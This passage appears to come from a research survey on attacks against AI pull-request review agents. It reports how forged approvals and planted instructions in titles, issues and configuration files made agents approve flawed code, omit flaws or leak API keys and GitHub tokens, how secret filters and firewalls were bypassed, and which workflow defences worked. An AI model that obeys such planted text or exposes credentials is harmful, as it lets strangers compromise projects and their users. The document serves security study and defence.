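The weaker agents rejected fewer than 35% of the pull requests when the description claimed that the team had approved the change or that another program needed it. They rejected more than half when the description presented the change as a security improvement.

GPT-5.4-nano caught false claims more often when it could check them against the code. When a description mentioned new tests that the pull request did not contain, the model often noticed and rejected the change. When the description of the same code instead cited an earlier decision that the attacker had invented, the model tended to approve. Nothing in the code could contradict that claim, but the agents had a tool for listing recent pull requests. If there is no record of a claimed approval, that is a good reason to stop and ask.

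GLM-5, a stronger model, also did worst when the description claimed that the change had already been approved. Of the changes it accepted with such a claim, it rejected over 80% when the same code came with other descriptions. It could evidently find something wrong with most of these changes, but deferred to the claimed approval.

How easily a claim can be checked only partly explains how well it works. Claims to fix a bug and claims to improve security both have to be checked against the rest of the project, yet the first were among the most effective descriptions and the second among the least. An author can present almost any change in behaviour as a bug fix, but a change that visibly deletes a protection is hard to present as a security improvement. The effect of appeals to urgency varied widely between models. Grok Code Fast rejected 10% of the pull requests that used them, while DeepSeek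 V4 Flash rejected 80%.

### Results for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest agents in the test, rejected at least about 70% of the hard cases under each of the 15 descriptions. They rejected over 90% when the descriptions were full of jargon.

GPT-5.5 investigated more and made heavier use of the search tools, but Opus 4.7 was far more likely to recognise the deception. In about a quarter of its reviews, Opus 4.7 called the justification fabricated or described the pull request as an attempt to bring back a flaw, compared with fewer than 1% of GPT-5.5's reviews.

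GPT-5.5 could still accept a misleading description if it was coherent. In one case it approved a change that logged people in automatically after they confirmed an email address, because the code and tests matched the description. A reviewer who only checks that the code matches its description will approve a harmful change if the author describes it as intended behaviour.

The 70% figure does not measure how many of the approvals the descriptions caused, because *SEVRA-BENCH* does not include the same changes with empty descriptions. Some of the flaws may have been too hard for the agents to find whatever the description said. The flaws are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. If they did, new flaws would be harder to catch.

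### Rejecting a change for the wrong reason

An agent can reject a harmful change without finding the flaw. Melo and colleagues therefore also counted how often the agent's explanation identified the security problem. For SQL injection, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each identified it in over 80% of cases. When the flaw was that a program used memory it had already released, Opus 4.7 identified it in only 30% of cases and GPT-5.5 in only 20%.

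This count is strict. Agents often described the programming error correctly, such as a missing check that lets a program read past the end of a block of memory, but did not explain how an attacker could exploit it. A maintainer could still fix the code from that description.

A review is less useful if it blocks a harmful change because of an unrelated problem. Chen and colleagues describe a change that let a user of one project reach another project's data. The review agent blocked it, but the problem it reported was how a web page displayed secret values. If the change's author fixed the page and resubmitted, the agent would have no remaining reason to block the change, and the data would still be exposed.

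Chen and colleagues compared their own reviewer, PRGuard, with the commercial service CodeRabbit on pull requests containing 12 real flaws. Each blocked 10 of the pull requests, but PRGuard correctly explained the flaw in all 10 of its rejections and CodeRabbit in only 4. The comparison favours PRGuard because it had originally found these 12 flaws. Even so, CodeRabbit's result shows that counting rejections can greatly overstate how many flaws a reviewer has understood.

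### Detection and willingness to flag

Like Cloudflare's collection of scripts, *SEVRA-BENCH* contains no harmless examples, so an agent that rejected everything would score 100%. Judging a reviewer also requires knowing its false alarm rate, the share of sound code it flags.

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, measured both rates. They asked six models whether each file was vulnerable, using 247 files with a known flaw and 250 in which programmers had fixed one. Each model judged every file under five prompts, for a total of 14,910 queries. One prompt was neutral, two suggested a flaw with different degrees of certainty, and two suggested there was none.

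The table compares the neutral prompt with the strongest "no bug" prompt, which stated that the code was free of a particular type of flaw. The gap is the share of vulnerable files flagged minus the share of fixed files flagged, in percentage points.

| Model | Neutral: vulnerable files flagged | Neutral: fixed files flagged | Gap | "No bug": vulnerable files flagged | "No bug": fixed files flagged | Gap |
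|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 0.4 | 3.6% | 2.0% | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% | 0.0 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 1.6 | 53.8% | 49.2% | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% | 2.7 | 79.4% | 66.4% | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 1.7 | 75.5% | 54.9% | 20.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 7.7 | 88.8% | 71.2% | 17.6 |

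GPT-4o mini's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 3.6% mainly because the model flagged far fewer files of any kind with the "no bug" prompt. With the neutral prompt, it flagged 240 of the 247 vulnerable files (97.2%) and 242 of the 250 fixed ones (96.8%). With the "no bug" prompt, it flagged 9 (3.6%) and 5 (2.0%). The gaps between the two rates, 0.4 points and 1.6 points, are both within a margin of error of about 3 points, so there is no clear sign that the model could tell vulnerable files from fixed ones under either prompt.

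Claude Opus 4.5 did somewhat better. Its gap was 7.7 points (95.7 − 88.0) with the neutral prompt and 17.6 points (88.8 − 71.2) with the "no bug" prompt.

The "no bug" prompt made all the models flag fewer files, which could reveal any existing ability to tell vulnerable files from fixed ones without improving the models' judgement. A model that flags nearly every file can't have a large gap between its flag rates for the two groups. With the neutral prompt, GPT-4o mini passed only 15 files as safe, so its gap would have been just 6 points even if all 15 had been fixed files.

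### Alarms that were right after all

Some of the alarms on fixed files were correct, because a file can contain several bugs and the programmers had fixed only the one on record. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked 240 of these alarms by hand and found that about 25% pointed to real bugs. For Opus 4.5, the share was 57.5%. If that sample is typical, Opus 4.5 raised false alarms on about 37% of the fixed files, not 88%.

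The detection rate can overstate how often a model finds the recorded flaw, because a model can flag a vulnerable file for the wrong reason. Only 54.0% of Opus 4.5's detections identified the recorded flaw with the neutral prompt, compared with 61.5% with the "no bug" prompt. Multiplying these shares by the detection rates shows that Opus 4.5 found the recorded flaw in about 52% of vulnerable files with the neutral prompt and 55% with the "no bug" prompt. The "no bug" prompt lowered its detection rate by 7 points but apparently did not make it miss more of the recorded flaws.

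GPT-4o mini, by contrast, probably lost dozens of real findings along with its false alarms. With the "no bug" prompt, it correctly identified the recorded flaw in just 8 files. At least 29% of its 240 earlier detections had not been plainly wrong, though some of those were vague. A maintainer who relied on it would have been worse off with the "no bug" prompt, but using the earlier detections would have meant sorting through alarms on nearly every file.

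In this experiment, the "no bug" claim was in the operator's prompt. An attacker can normally write only in the pull request, where there is more reason to doubt the claim.

### A volume knob

Shahriar and colleagues found that when the information around a piece of code raised the detection rate, it raised the false alarm rate nearly as much. They tested 435 vulnerable functions and 435 fixed ones, with reassuring and alarming versions of each kind of context. Across 48 comparisons, a context that raised the detection rate by 10 percentage points raised the false alarm rate by 9.9 points on average. For example, when the prompt stressed the danger of missing a flaw instead of the benefit of clearing safe code, the share of vulnerable functions that Llama 3.3 flagged rose by 35 points, and the share of fixed functions it flagged rose by 37.

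Shahriar and colleagues compare this to a volume knob. Turning it up makes the model report more flaws, but the share of its reports that concern vulnerable code stays near 50%, the same as guessing when half the functions are vulnerable. The extra reports also often misidentified the flaw. When the prompt attributed the code to a senior security engineer, GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions that it had previously missed, but it correctly identified the flaw in only two.

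They then put the reassurance in the details of a simulated pull request, where an attacker could put it. The forged details suggested a respected author, mentioned that false alarms slow a project down, and listed analysis tools that had supposedly found nothing. Each model had already flagged some of the vulnerable functions without these details, and the table shows how many of those it called safe when the details were added. For the last column, the operator's instructions also warned the model that the details might be misleading.

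| Model | Forged details | Forged details and a detailed warning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 97.2% | 69.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.9% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 88.7% | 67.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 74.7% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.8% | 24.6% |

The warning helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 a great deal but barely helped Llama 4 Maverick. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with the warning, and Shahriar and colleagues do not explain why.

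These figures need the same caution as GPT-4o mini's. The attack test used only vulnerable code, so it doesn't show whether alarms on sound code also fell, although the first experiment suggests they would have. The comparison was with code that came with no details, and an honest description might also have changed some of the verdicts. A flawed change gets through whether the model has become worse at telling flawed code from sound code or just flags less code overall. Defenders need to know which has happened, because if the model flags sound and flawed code equally often, making it flag more won't fix the problem.

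### Deployed review tools

Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested two tools that real projects use, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, in private copies of 20 projects. The tools used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers prepared 33 changes that each reintroduced a known flaw. When the description only named the changed files, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 changes and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. The researchers traced CodeRabbit's three approvals to a fault in its software, which they reported to the company.

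Fixed templates did not help the attacker. In 264 tests, the researchers tried eight combinations of stock claims about the author's authority, the correctness of the code and the purpose of the change. Claude Code approved only one of the 29 previously rejected changes, and rejected it in all five repeat reviews. The claims sometimes backfired. Claude Code had approved one change with the bare description, but rejected it when the description promised a protection that the code removed. In another review, it wrote that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments".

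An adaptive attacker got 32 of the 33 changes approved, including the four that the tools had approved with a bare description.

Differences in the tests may explain why the templates failed while the descriptions in *SEVRA-BENCH* fooled the weaker agents most of the time. Each *SEVRA-BENCH* description was written for a particular change, and many of the agents ran on weaker models. The agents' instructions also didn't mention security, whereas a real project's instructions may include an explicit request for a security review, as in an example reproduced by Alexopoulos and colleagues.

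### Newer reviewers

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, repeated both kinds of test in October 2026 on 159 known flaws. Their reviewers ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, could run the code, and had instructions to inspect every changed part and consider security. An attack counted only if the reviewer approved the change and a test confirmed that the flaw still worked. The attacker had up to five attempts per flaw:

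| Descriptions | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Five fixed styles from *SEVRA-BENCH* | 7 of 159 (4.4%) | 2 of 159 (1.3%) |
| Rewritten after each rejection | 13 of 159 (8.2%) | 2 of 159 (1.3%) |

A better model can't explain the whole improvement, because both studies tested GPT-5.5. In *SEVRA-BENCH* it approved up to about 30% of the hard cases under the most effective description, but in Gong and colleagues' study five descriptions together got only 2 of 159 flaws past it. Part of the difference must come from the cases, since Gong and colleagues did not select pull requests that had already fooled a weaker model. The instruction to consider security and the ability to run the code probably also helped, but the study did not test them separately.

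With 159 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the adaptive attack is 4.8% to 13.5% on Sonnet 5 and 0.3% to 4.5% on GPT-5.5. In a separate check on 33 of the flaws, Sonnet 5 approved every genuine fix, so it did not get its result by rejecting everything. However, it had earlier approved a harmful change for each of these 33 flaws, so it may have been unusually lenient towards them.

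## Review agents that hold repository credentials

An attacker can use a false description to get a harmful change approved, but one who steals a project's access keys may not need approval. Review agents in build pipelines often have access to these keys while they read text written by strangers.

### From a pull request to a secret

Suppose the library keeps its website's code in a public project on GitHub and wants a model to review every pull request. One of its developers adds a workflow, a settings file that tells GitHub what job to run and when. The job might start when a stranger opens a pull request, posts a comment, or opens an issue (a bug report or suggestion that anyone with a GitHub account can submit). GitHub sets up a runner, the workflow copies the project's files onto it, and the agent starts work with the stranger's text in its prompt.

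The job usually holds at least two secrets. An API key lets the agent use the model at the library's expense. A GitHub access key lets the agent read the project, post comments and, with some settings, change the code. According to Microsoft, the runner may also hold keys for cloud services and for publishing packages. Anyone who stole the publishing key could release malware in the library's name.

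The agent's output goes into a comment, the job's log, a summary page or a proposed change, and in a public project anyone can read these. If planted text gets the agent to look up a key and include it in its review, the attacker can read the key there and doesn't need a server to receive it.

GitHub guards against this by default. Outsiders normally propose changes from a fork, which is their own copy of the project, and GitHub withholds the project's secrets from jobs started by these pull requests. The agent's API key is one of those secrets, so the agent can't review the changes. A project that wants automatic reviews of outsiders' work can instead use the `pull_request_target` trigger, which supplies the secrets. Jobs that start when somebody opens an issue can also have access to secrets.

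### Comment and Control

*Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026) describes attacks of this kind on agents from three companies. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped extend the work from Anthropic's agent to the other two.

| Agent | Where the planted text sat | What leaked | Where it appeared | Reward to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Anthropic API key and GitHub access key | Review comment and job log | $100 |
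| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Gemini API key | Public comment on the issue | $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | Hidden part of an issue | Four GitHub and Copilot credentials | A file in a pull request | $500 |

The Anthropic and Google agents could start without the maintainers doing anything. Copilot started only when somebody assigned it the issue, but that person couldn't see the planted text in GitHub's normal view.

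Copilot also had three protections that did not depend on the model, and Guan got past all of them. One removed secrets from the commands the agent ran, but other programs on the same machine still held them. Another scanned the agent's changes for keys, but recognised only keys in their usual format. The third was a firewall that blocked most outside addresses but had to allow GitHub, because the agent delivers its work there. The attacker would collect the keys from GitHub too.

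Guan demonstrates the attacks but does not report success rates or any real thefts, or name the models behind the agents. Anthropic rated the flaw in its agent 9.4 out of 10 for severity, blocked the command used in the demonstration and added a warning to its documentation. Guan objects that another command has the same effect. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. After Guan sent more evidence, GitHub paid the reward, described the exposure as an "architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions.

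### Who can start Claude's agent

By default, the Claude Code GitHub Action, Anthropic's general-purpose agent for GitHub, ignores anyone without write access, which is permission to change the project's code. RyotaK, a researcher at the security company GMO Flatt Security, found a way around this check in *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026). The check trusted every GitHub App, a type of automated account, presumably because administrators normally install them. However, an app can open an issue in any public project, even one where nobody has installed it, so a stranger could create an app and use it to start the agent.

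Text planted in the issue could then lead the agent to reveal credentials, which an attacker could exchange for a more powerful key and use to change the project's code and workflows. Anthropic used the action in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached every project that relied on it.

RyotaK also found that Anthropic's published example workflow for sorting new issues used an unsafe setting that let anyone start the agent. Anthropic's documentation marked the setting "RISKY" and recommended it only for jobs with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues. The example was a job of that kind, and many projects had copied it. But the key it exposed also allowed editing issues, so an attacker could use it to change a trusted person's issue before a more powerful Claude job read it.

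In January 2026, Anthropic fixed the app bypass in four days. The problems with the example took several rounds of fixes between February and April, because RyotaK kept finding ways around them. By default, the action now rejects apps and no longer posts a public summary of each job. It also ignores text edited after the job starts and removes secrets from the commands the agent runs. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 and paid RyotaK $4,800 in total.

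Unlike Guan, RyotaK reports real attacks, in which attackers exploited variants of the unsafe configuration before the article came out in June. On 17 February somebody exploited a similar configuration at Cline, an open-source coding agent. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) cites Cline's own account of an unauthorised release of its software on npm that day. RyotaK does not report that anyone used the app bypass.

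### Gaps in the repairs

An agent can still have access to secrets that are withheld from the commands it runs. Microsoft found in April that Claude Code's file-reading tool ran outside this protection and could still read the Anthropic API key. In a laboratory test, planted text disguised as a compliance review contained a request for the key in a slightly altered form, and Claude supplied it. GitHub automatically hides keys that it recognises, but it did not recognise the altered key. Microsoft does not say which version of the model it tested.

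Microsoft reported the gap on 29 April, and Anthropic closed it on 5 May in version 2.1.128 by blocking the tool's access to sensitive system files. Microsoft mentions no real attack that used this gap, but it had started looking after it saw people plant text in public projects to target several companies' agents. In the copied documentation project described earlier, the text posed as a request for a diagnostic feature, and the agent added hidden code to a page and proposed the change. If a maintainer had merged the change, the page would have sent visitors' login sessions to the attacker.

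CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a way around the rule that the agent ignores text added after a job starts. A collaborator who could sort issues but not change code could move the cutoff later, then feed new text to a job that a maintainer had already authorised. Anthropic rated this vulnerability 7.5. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) records another way to leak stolen data. Claude Code had approved every page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in advance, including pages that attackers control, so an agent's requests to those pages could carry a hidden message.

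Most of these fixes blocked one way to reach a key or one way to send it out, but left the key on the same machine as the untrusted text. Microsoft recommends a more general rule, that no agent should combine untrusted text, access to secrets and the ability to change or send things.

### Testing real pipelines

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test attacks on working pipelines. For each test, it creates a temporary project on GitHub, installs a workflow, submits the attack and lets the agent run. It then checks GitHub's records to see what happened and deletes the project. When an attack was meant to make the agent overlook a flaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the review and the researchers checked its verdict.

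Testing in real pipelines matters because the result depends on details that simulations leave out. The researchers compared GitInject with three existing test suites on 69 combinations of attack, task and model, 14 of which succeeded in real pipelines. The best of the three suites, AgentDojo, missed 10 of the 14 and predicted 8 successes that did not happen. The other two missed all 14 because their simulated runners held no keys for an agent to find.

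GitInject tested eleven attacks on the Claude Code Action, OpenAI's Codex Action, Google's Gemini CLI Action and Cline. At least one serious attack worked on each. The attack text was planted in a pull request, an issue, or a configuration file that tells the agent about a project's rules and habits. Claude's is called `CLAUDE.md`, and the other companies have equivalents.

The agent treats a project's configuration file as instructions from its operator, because the file normally comes from the project's maintainers. But when the agent reviews a pull request, the workflow may copy the proposed version of the project onto the runner, including any configuration file that its author added or changed. The agent loads this file before it starts the review, so a stranger can do almost the same thing as rewriting the operator's instructions, which an attacker normally can't do.

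The table shows how many attacks worked on each model. The researchers ran each attack five times and always got the same result.

| Model | Text in a pull request or issue | Configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
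| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Four of 30 attacks worked when placed in a pull request or issue, compared with 14 of 18 in a configuration file. The wording doesn't explain the difference, because the same request for the Gemini API key failed on all three Gemini models when it was in the pull request description and worked on all three when it was in the configuration file.

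Some of the configuration files contained misleading information about the agent's task instead of a request for a key. In one test, the pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw. The file contained a claim that a separate team reviewed such code and an instruction not to comment on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 both left the flaw out of their reviews, but Claude reported it when the file was absent.

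Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both configuration-file attacks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, resisted neither. A project can't assume that a newer model will solve the problem. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026. An attack that failed all five attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 43%. The researchers also tried ten rewordings of two attacks on Sonnet 4.5. All worked when placed in the configuration file, and none worked in the pull request description.

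When the researchers ran Claude Code on GitLab and Hugging Face, the same two attacks placed in a configuration file worked five times out of five. A request for the access key in the pull request description worked every time on Hugging Face but always failed on GitHub and GitLab. The paper does not name the model used for this comparison. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face set-up did not separate the description from the operator's instructions, but they did not check.

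Two of the attacks needed neither a configuration file nor a stolen key. When Cline was running on GPT-4o mini, it replied to a stranger's issue with a list of the owner's private projects. A very long pull request could also add about $1.11 to the owner's bill with Opus 4.7, or $0.32 if the model refused the task. A hundred such pull requests would cost at most about $111, which is a nuisance for most organisations but could matter to a volunteer project.

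### Whether a stranger could start these agents

GitInject shows what happens once an agent runs, but an outsider might not have been able to start every agent in the test. Isbarov and colleagues kept the default trigger for Claude's and OpenAI's pull request reviewers. Under that trigger, GitHub withholds secrets from an outsider's pull request, including the API key each agent needs to use its model. By default, Claude's action also doesn't run for people without write access. The researchers argue that the default trigger doesn't prevent planted text from steering an agent, but they don't explain how the agent would get its API key. For Gemini, they switched to the trigger that supplies secrets, which Google documents with a security warning.

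In another of their own tests, they planted text in an error message for a version of Claude's agent that repairs failed builds. The attack replaced a released version of the software in all five runs from the owner's account, but the job never started from an outsider's account, so they dropped the attack from the study.

The projects most at risk are therefore those that have opened automatic reviews to outsiders. Nobody has published a count of them. In September 2026 a search of GitHub found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Claude's action, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's and 1,600 that mention Google's, but many of these probably serve only a project's own developers.

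### Which defences worked

Isbarov and colleagues then tested several changes to the workflows against nine of the attacks and checked whether the agent could still do five ordinary review tasks.

| Change to the workflow | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't save the GitHub access key on the runner's disk | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
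| Delete Markdown files, including configuration files, before the review | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Review only trusted authors' pull requests | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Don't save the key, restrict tools and delete Markdown files | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| The previous three changes, and only trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

All nine attacks worked without a defence, so the researchers must have paired each one with a model it could fool. The table shows which attacks each change stopped, but doesn't give the success rate for a typical attack. The attacker did not adapt to the defences.

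Keeping the GitHub access key off the disk takes one line in the workflow and had no drawbacks in these tests. It stopped three thefts, but it didn't protect the Gemini API key, which the agent needs while it works. Restricting the agent's tools stopped all the key thefts. Neither change helped when the planted text was only an instruction to overlook a flaw, because the agent can do that without tools.

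Deleting the Markdown files stopped every configuration-file attack in the test, but it also prevents the agent from reviewing changes to the documentation. Deletion may not work for long, because the tools also load commands and settings from other types of file, which the researchers did not test, and the companies that make the tools keep adding more types.

The filter for trusted authors blocked all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders. An open-source project that relies on outside contributors would lose automatic reviews for most of the pull requests it wanted them for, which is a larger loss than the drop from five tasks to four. Preventing the agent from merging changes did not stop it from leaking keys or writing a misleading review, though the restriction is sensible for other reasons.

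### The dispute over responsibility

According to an article republished by ThreatCluster, Anthropic's documentation for its security-review agent says the agent is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. The documentation also recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer's approval before an outsider's contribution can start a job. By this reasoning, a project that runs the agent on strangers' text has configured it unsafely and is responsible for the risk.

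A maintainer can stop an attack by withholding approval. If the maintainer approves, however, the agent reads the same text with the same credentials, and Guan's Copilot demonstration shows that a person may not be able to see the planted text.

Researchers reply that the unsafe settings often came from the companies that make the tools. RyotaK found one in Anthropic's official example. Daelman reported in *PromptPwnd* in December 2025 that the same pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies and Google's Gemini CLI project, which Google patched within four days. According to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, researchers from Novee told the Black Hat conference in August 2026 that they had found critical flaws in Anthropic, Google and OpenAI projects, all running default configurations. All three companies released mitigations.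 It is hard to blame volunteer maintainers for settings that the tool makers got wrong in their own projects.

Some of the flaws also did not depend on how a project configured its agent. The app bypass worked against projects that had kept Anthropic's default and never chosen to let strangers use the agent. Google's Gemini CLI had a similar flaw. Google recommended a strict list of permitted commands for jobs that read strangers' issues, but in the mode that runs tools without asking for approval, the CLI ignored the operator's detailed list. Operators who followed Google's advice therefore had less protection than their settings indicated.

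The researchers also complain about the lack of publicity. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the three companies (Microsoft owns GitHub) published an advisory for Guan's findings or gave them a CVE number, the standard label for a known flaw. Projects that stay on a fixed version of a tool don't get fixes automatically, and without an advisory their maintainers may never learn that they need to update.

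The companies have publicly acknowledged some of the flaws. Nine days after Guan's disclosure, Google published an advisory, rated 10 out of 10 for severity, about the ignored command list and another flaw in Gemini CLI. The flaw in Claude Code's access to Hugging Face received a CVE number in June.

Google's advisory *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) also shows the limits of a safer default. Gemini CLI used to trust the settings in any project folder it found on a runner. Since version 0.39.1, it loads them only if the operator has marked the folder as trusted, which Google warned could break existing workflows. But Google tells operators whose agents read strangers' text to harden their workflows and then mark the folder as trusted. Doing so turns off the new protection and leaves the project dependent on its own hardening.

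## Filtering, marking and removing attacker text before the model reads it

An operator whose model must read strangers' text can change that text first. The software that builds the prompt can label the text as data, replace suspicious phrases or leave out whole fields, and a separate filter can block entries that look like prompt injection. The model's developer can also train it to give untrusted text less authority. All of these defences have stopped attacks in tests, but most of the tests used attack texts that had not been adapted to the defence.

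### Marking text as untrusted data

Marking takes almost no effort. The software puts a tag before and after each log field, and the operator tells the model in its instructions that anything between the tags is untrusted data. If a visitor to the library's website submits a browser name that contains a command, the model receives the command inside the tags.

Pandey and Bhujang tested marking on GPT-4o mini, alone and in two combinations. One combination added a scrubber, a program that searches the fields for phrases typical of prompt injection and replaces them with a placeholder. The other had no scrubber but restricted the model's answer to a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of three prepared recommendations. Averaged over the four classes of attacker text, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

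| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations | All three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Marking | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Marking and scrubbing | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Marking and fixed forms | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

Marking helped most against forged authority, where it cut the share of attacks that GPT-4o mini labelled benign from 68% to 15%. It helped much less against text that imitated the end of the log, where corrupted summaries fell from 96% to 75% and wrong labels stayed at 17%. The tags are text in the same stream as the log, so a forged ending can still mislead the model. Pandey and Bhujang also recommend escaping the contents of each field, which would stop an attacker from writing a working copy of a tag, but they did not test this.

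The averages in the table include two classes of text, plain orders and orders made to look encoded, that rarely or never worked even without a defence. For forged authority and imitated structure alone, the average success rate was 50.5% without defences, 33.2% with marking, 22.5% with scrubbing added and 23.5% with fixed forms added. Fixed forms therefore had no advantage over scrubbing against these more successful attacks. These figures cover only malicious entries, so they don't show whether the defences made the model raise more false alarms.

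A warning in the prompt also helped somewhat in code review. In Thornton's experiment, adversarial comments made five commercial models miss 14 flaws that they had caught without comments. When the prompt described all comments as untrusted, the number fell to 4. This count leaves out flaws that models caught only when the comments were present, so it may overstate the benefit.

Another option is to show the model less of the log. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes a tool called Sieve, which gives the model a few sample lines and has it write a program to search the rest. The prompt marks the sample lines as examples of the log's format. An attacker's line can influence the model only if it lands in the sample, but if it does, the model could write a program that runs safely but returns the wrong results. The paper therefore describes these measures as "defense-in-depth"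 rather than guarantees.

### Replacing suspicious phrases

In Pandey and Bhujang's test, the scrubber was most useful against imitated structure, which marking handled worst. Adding the scrubber to marking cut the share of corrupted summaries from 75% to 27% and the share of bad recommendations from 37% to 8%. Scrubbing suits imitated structure because the attacker has to write something that looks like an ending or a verdict, and a program can search for that.

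Other attacks succeeded more often with the scrubber than with marking alone. Forged authority led to bad recommendations 21% of the time, up from 11%. Plain orders corrupted 18 summaries (15%), up from 6 (5%). Pandey and Bhujang do not explain this increase. It may happen because the model loses evidence of an attack when the scrubber replaces the order with a placeholder.

If so, an operator could keep the evidence by having the scrubber raise an alert whenever it replaces text and storing the original entry for an analyst. A phrase list would still miss new wording. The library's scrubber might remove a note that claims to come from the security team but leave one that mentions a scheduled scan by an outside contractor. It also can't remove every mention of scans or administrators, because legitimate entries contain those words too.

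### Why forged authority did better with fixed forms

Oddly, adding a fixed form to marking raised the share of attacks with forged authority that GPT-4o mini labelled benign from 15% (18 of 120) to 33% (about 40 of 120). That difference is too large to put down to chance.

Pandey and Bhujang point out that a fixed form takes effect only after the model has read the attacker's text. A scrubber can remove some false claims before the model sees them. This difference helps explain why fixed forms did worse than scrubbing (33% against 22%). It can't explain why they did worse than marking alone, because marking also leaves the false claims in place.

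The restriction itself must therefore have caused some of the damage. Pandey and Bhujang think that the form forces the model to choose one label, and that the model's deference to the forged role tips the choice towards "benign". Without the form, the model might answer that an entry looks like an attack but carries a note from an administrator. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the paper calls the choice binary although its example form also allows "suspicious".

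Fixed forms did help with summaries, where they lowered the success rate of forged authority from 44% to 24% and of imitated structure from 75% to 38%. But the summaries lose detail, so an analyst who wants to know what happened overnight gets a template sentence. A form may work well only when the model also has clear criteria for filling it in, as it did in Nakajima's safest request.

### Several layers at once

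Karanjai and colleagues combined an input filter, a hardened prompt and a check on the model's output. In their LogInject benchmark, this combination reduced the attack success rate by 90.4%, to 8.4%. These figures are consistent with a starting rate of 88.2%, the highest success rate without defences.

The shares of attacks that still worked were close, at 8.4% for LogInject and 11.8% for Pandey and Bhujang's best result. LogInject's reduction was larger, 90.4% compared with 56%, because its attacks were much more successful to begin with, while Pandey and Bhujang's started at 26.6%. The two studies also used different attacks and models, and the 90.4% is for all three layers together, so it doesn't show how much the input filter contributed.

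An input filter that checks one log entry at a time can miss an attack spread over several. Karanjai and colleagues split attacker text into fragments and put them in separate entries, none of which had to look suspicious by itself. The model received the entries together and could combine the fragments. These attacks succeeded 76.4% of the time. To catch them, a filter would have to read the same batch of entries as the model.

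### Guardrail classifiers

A guardrail classifier is a separate filter trained to spot prompt injection. It checks the text before the model reads it, and the surrounding software can then block the text or warn the operator. Unlike a scrubber, it doesn't depend on a list of phrases, so in principle it can recognise an attack in new wording.

In the LogJack experiment, Shah tested three cloud companies' filters and an open-source classifier on the 32 attack texts. Microsoft's Prompt Shield caught one, the most blatant command, and Google's Model Armor caught none. Protect AI's classifier caught one, but it also flagged one of the ten benign controls, so there is no sign that it could tell attacks from ordinary logs. Amazon's filter did not inspect what the agent's tools returned, so it never checked the logs. An operator could switch on a filter like Amazon's and wrongly assume that it covers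 everything the agent reads.

All the filters detected the same texts when Shah presented them without the log formatting. He concludes that timestamps, error levels and service names disguise the attacks. Developers train classifiers mostly on direct orders to ignore instructions, but a false repair note in the middle of an error log looks like something an engineer wrote.

This suggests separately checking each field that an outsider can write, before the software assembles the log entry. The library's web server can identify which words came from the visitor, so it could send only those to the filter. Shah did not test this, and an attacker could respond by adding fake timestamps and error levels to the text. Error messages would also be harder to check this way, because a program has already mixed the visitor's words with its own.

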